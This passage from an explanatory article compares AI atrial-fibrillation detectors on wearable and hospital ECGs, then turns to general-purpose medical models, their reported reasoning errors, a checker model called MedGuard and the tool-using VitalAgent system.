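Here, a large and varied collection of hospital ECGs was as useful as recordings from the right device. This is evidence against the simplest version of the argument for a narrow scope, that a new device produces unfamiliar cases and therefore errors. The chest-strap study by Rantula and colleagues is further evidence against it, since their network detected AF on a single-lead strap after training on ECGs with more leads.

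Both AUROCs are modest, though. An AUROC of 0.672 means that a person who later develops AF gets a higher score than a person who does not only about two-thirds of the time. Perhaps half a minute of normal rhythm contains little information about future AF in people over 65, so that even a network perfectly suited to the device could not do much better. Equal AUROCs would then be weak evidence of how well either network works on unfamiliar recordings. The test is also imprecise, because only 3.1% of the people screened developed AF. When the researchers added age and sex to the first network, its AUROC was 0.695, with a confidence interval of 0.637 to 0.742.

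Models that use 12-lead ECGs have scored higher. *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms*, a review, lists an AUROC of 0.87 for one large American study and about 0.80 for another that predicted AF over several years. The comparison puts the handheld network at a disadvantage, because the 0.87 study looked for people who had already had AF or would have it within 30 days. A third model's AUROC fell from 0.79 on its own hospital's data to 0.75 elsewhere, so accuracy on this task can also drop on outside data.

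The handheld network performed worse on paroxysmal AF, the kind a watch could most usefully find, than on persistent AF (AUROC 0.601 versus 0.717). Menon and colleagues note that trained medical assistants made the recordings and that people at home may produce noisier ones.

Apple combined broad training with a narrow question in its hypertension feature. It first trained a network to recognize general features of the pulse wave, using recordings from more than 86,000 people without blood pressure data. Apple then needed blood pressure readings from only about 9,800 people to train the simpler model that produces the hypertension score. Broad training may therefore make it easier to add a condition, but it does not reduce the number of patients needed to test the new feature.

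Developers can also adjust a model when it is applied to new data, and Zvuloni and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A hospital or watch maker that has new recordings without diagnoses can recalibrate the model to the new signals, although this works less well when the new data differ greatly from the old. If it also has diagnoses, it can test and update the model repeatedly. A watch maker rarely has diagnoses for its users, so it can usually only recalibrate.

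### Systems that can answer any question

General-purpose AI models have no fixed list of diseases. They accept a description of symptoms, an image or watch data and answer in free text, so they can name a disease that no developer chose in advance. This removes the main weakness of the broad system in the earlier numerical example, whose list never included the correct diagnosis for an unfamiliar case.

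A broad system can also find causes of AF that an AF detector has no label for, such as an overactive thyroid. A watch may detect the AF correctly, but it cannot report the thyroid disease. A model that also has the patient's symptoms and blood test results can flag thyroid disease as a possible cause, and treating it may matter as much as treating the AF.

The same freedom allows kinds of error that an AF detector cannot make. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which presents software for checking the answers of medical AI models, gives several examples:

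- A model reading a laboratory report attached the result of one blood test, 204.5 units per litre, to a different test whose actual result was 39.
- A model described free air and leaked contrast dye on a CT scan that showed no sign of either.
- A model miscalculated a standard score for the severity of liver disease.
- A model justified a cholesterol drug by citing a guideline that excludes patients with cholesterol as high as the patient's.

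None of these cases involves a rare disease. Blood tests, CT scans and cholesterol guidelines are familiar material, so the errors come from the number of steps between the evidence and the answer. The report's examples were chosen to illustrate what its software checks, and they do not show how often current models make such mistakes.

A second model can catch some of the errors. The largest version of MedGuard, one such model, averaged an F1 score of 87.4% across 11 sets of test answers. F1 combines sensitivity and PPV, and if the two were equal, the model would miss about one unsafe answer in eight. It also labels an answer unsafe when there is too little information to judge it, much as a watch leaves a poor recording unclassified.

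Another approach is to have a general model use narrow ones. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about ECG and pulse data, such as how often the wearer's rhythm was irregular in the past hour. A language model chooses among 29 tools, including programs that measure heart rate and classify ECGs, and writes an answer from their results. The language model never receives the raw signal. On a test of 1,862 questions, the system scored more than 25 percentage points higher than the other language-model systems tested.

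VitalAgent answers a broad range of questions, but its decisions about AF come mainly from ECGFounder, a network that analyses only ECGs. Huang and colleagues say this network was trained on more than ten million ECGs. An AF alert requires signs of AF in three consecutive ten-second stretches. The argument for a narrow scope can still apply to ECGFounder, but the language model adds the risk of choosing the wrong tool or misusing a result. Zhu and colleagues try to limit this risk by having the system check for missing results and for conflicts between tools.

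The researchers' test cannot show how the system handles unfamiliar diseases. They derived the questions from four existing datasets on heart rhythm, physical activity and stress, so every question can be answered from the data. The test of alerts used stored recordings from 69 people, with 47 episodes of AF or flutter, and did not measure whether alerts changed anyone's treatment.

It is also hard to tell which cases are unfamiliar to a general-purpose model. He and colleagues knew that their model had never received an ECG from Tianjin. A general-purpose model may have learned from textbooks, case reports and published test questions, so a rare disease with a famous case report may be more familiar to it than a common disease with an unusual course. A fair test would use patient records created after the model's training ended and score common and rare diseases separately.

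Such a test would also need specialists to diagnose the same cases from the same information. If the model matched the specialists on common diseases but did worse than them on rare ones, the most likely cause would be its unfamiliarity with the rare diseases. If the specialists did as badly as the model on the rare diseases, those diseases would be hard to recognise from the information available. Nine patients with a disease, the number there apparently were with mitral stenosis in Beijing, would be too few to tell which explanation was right.
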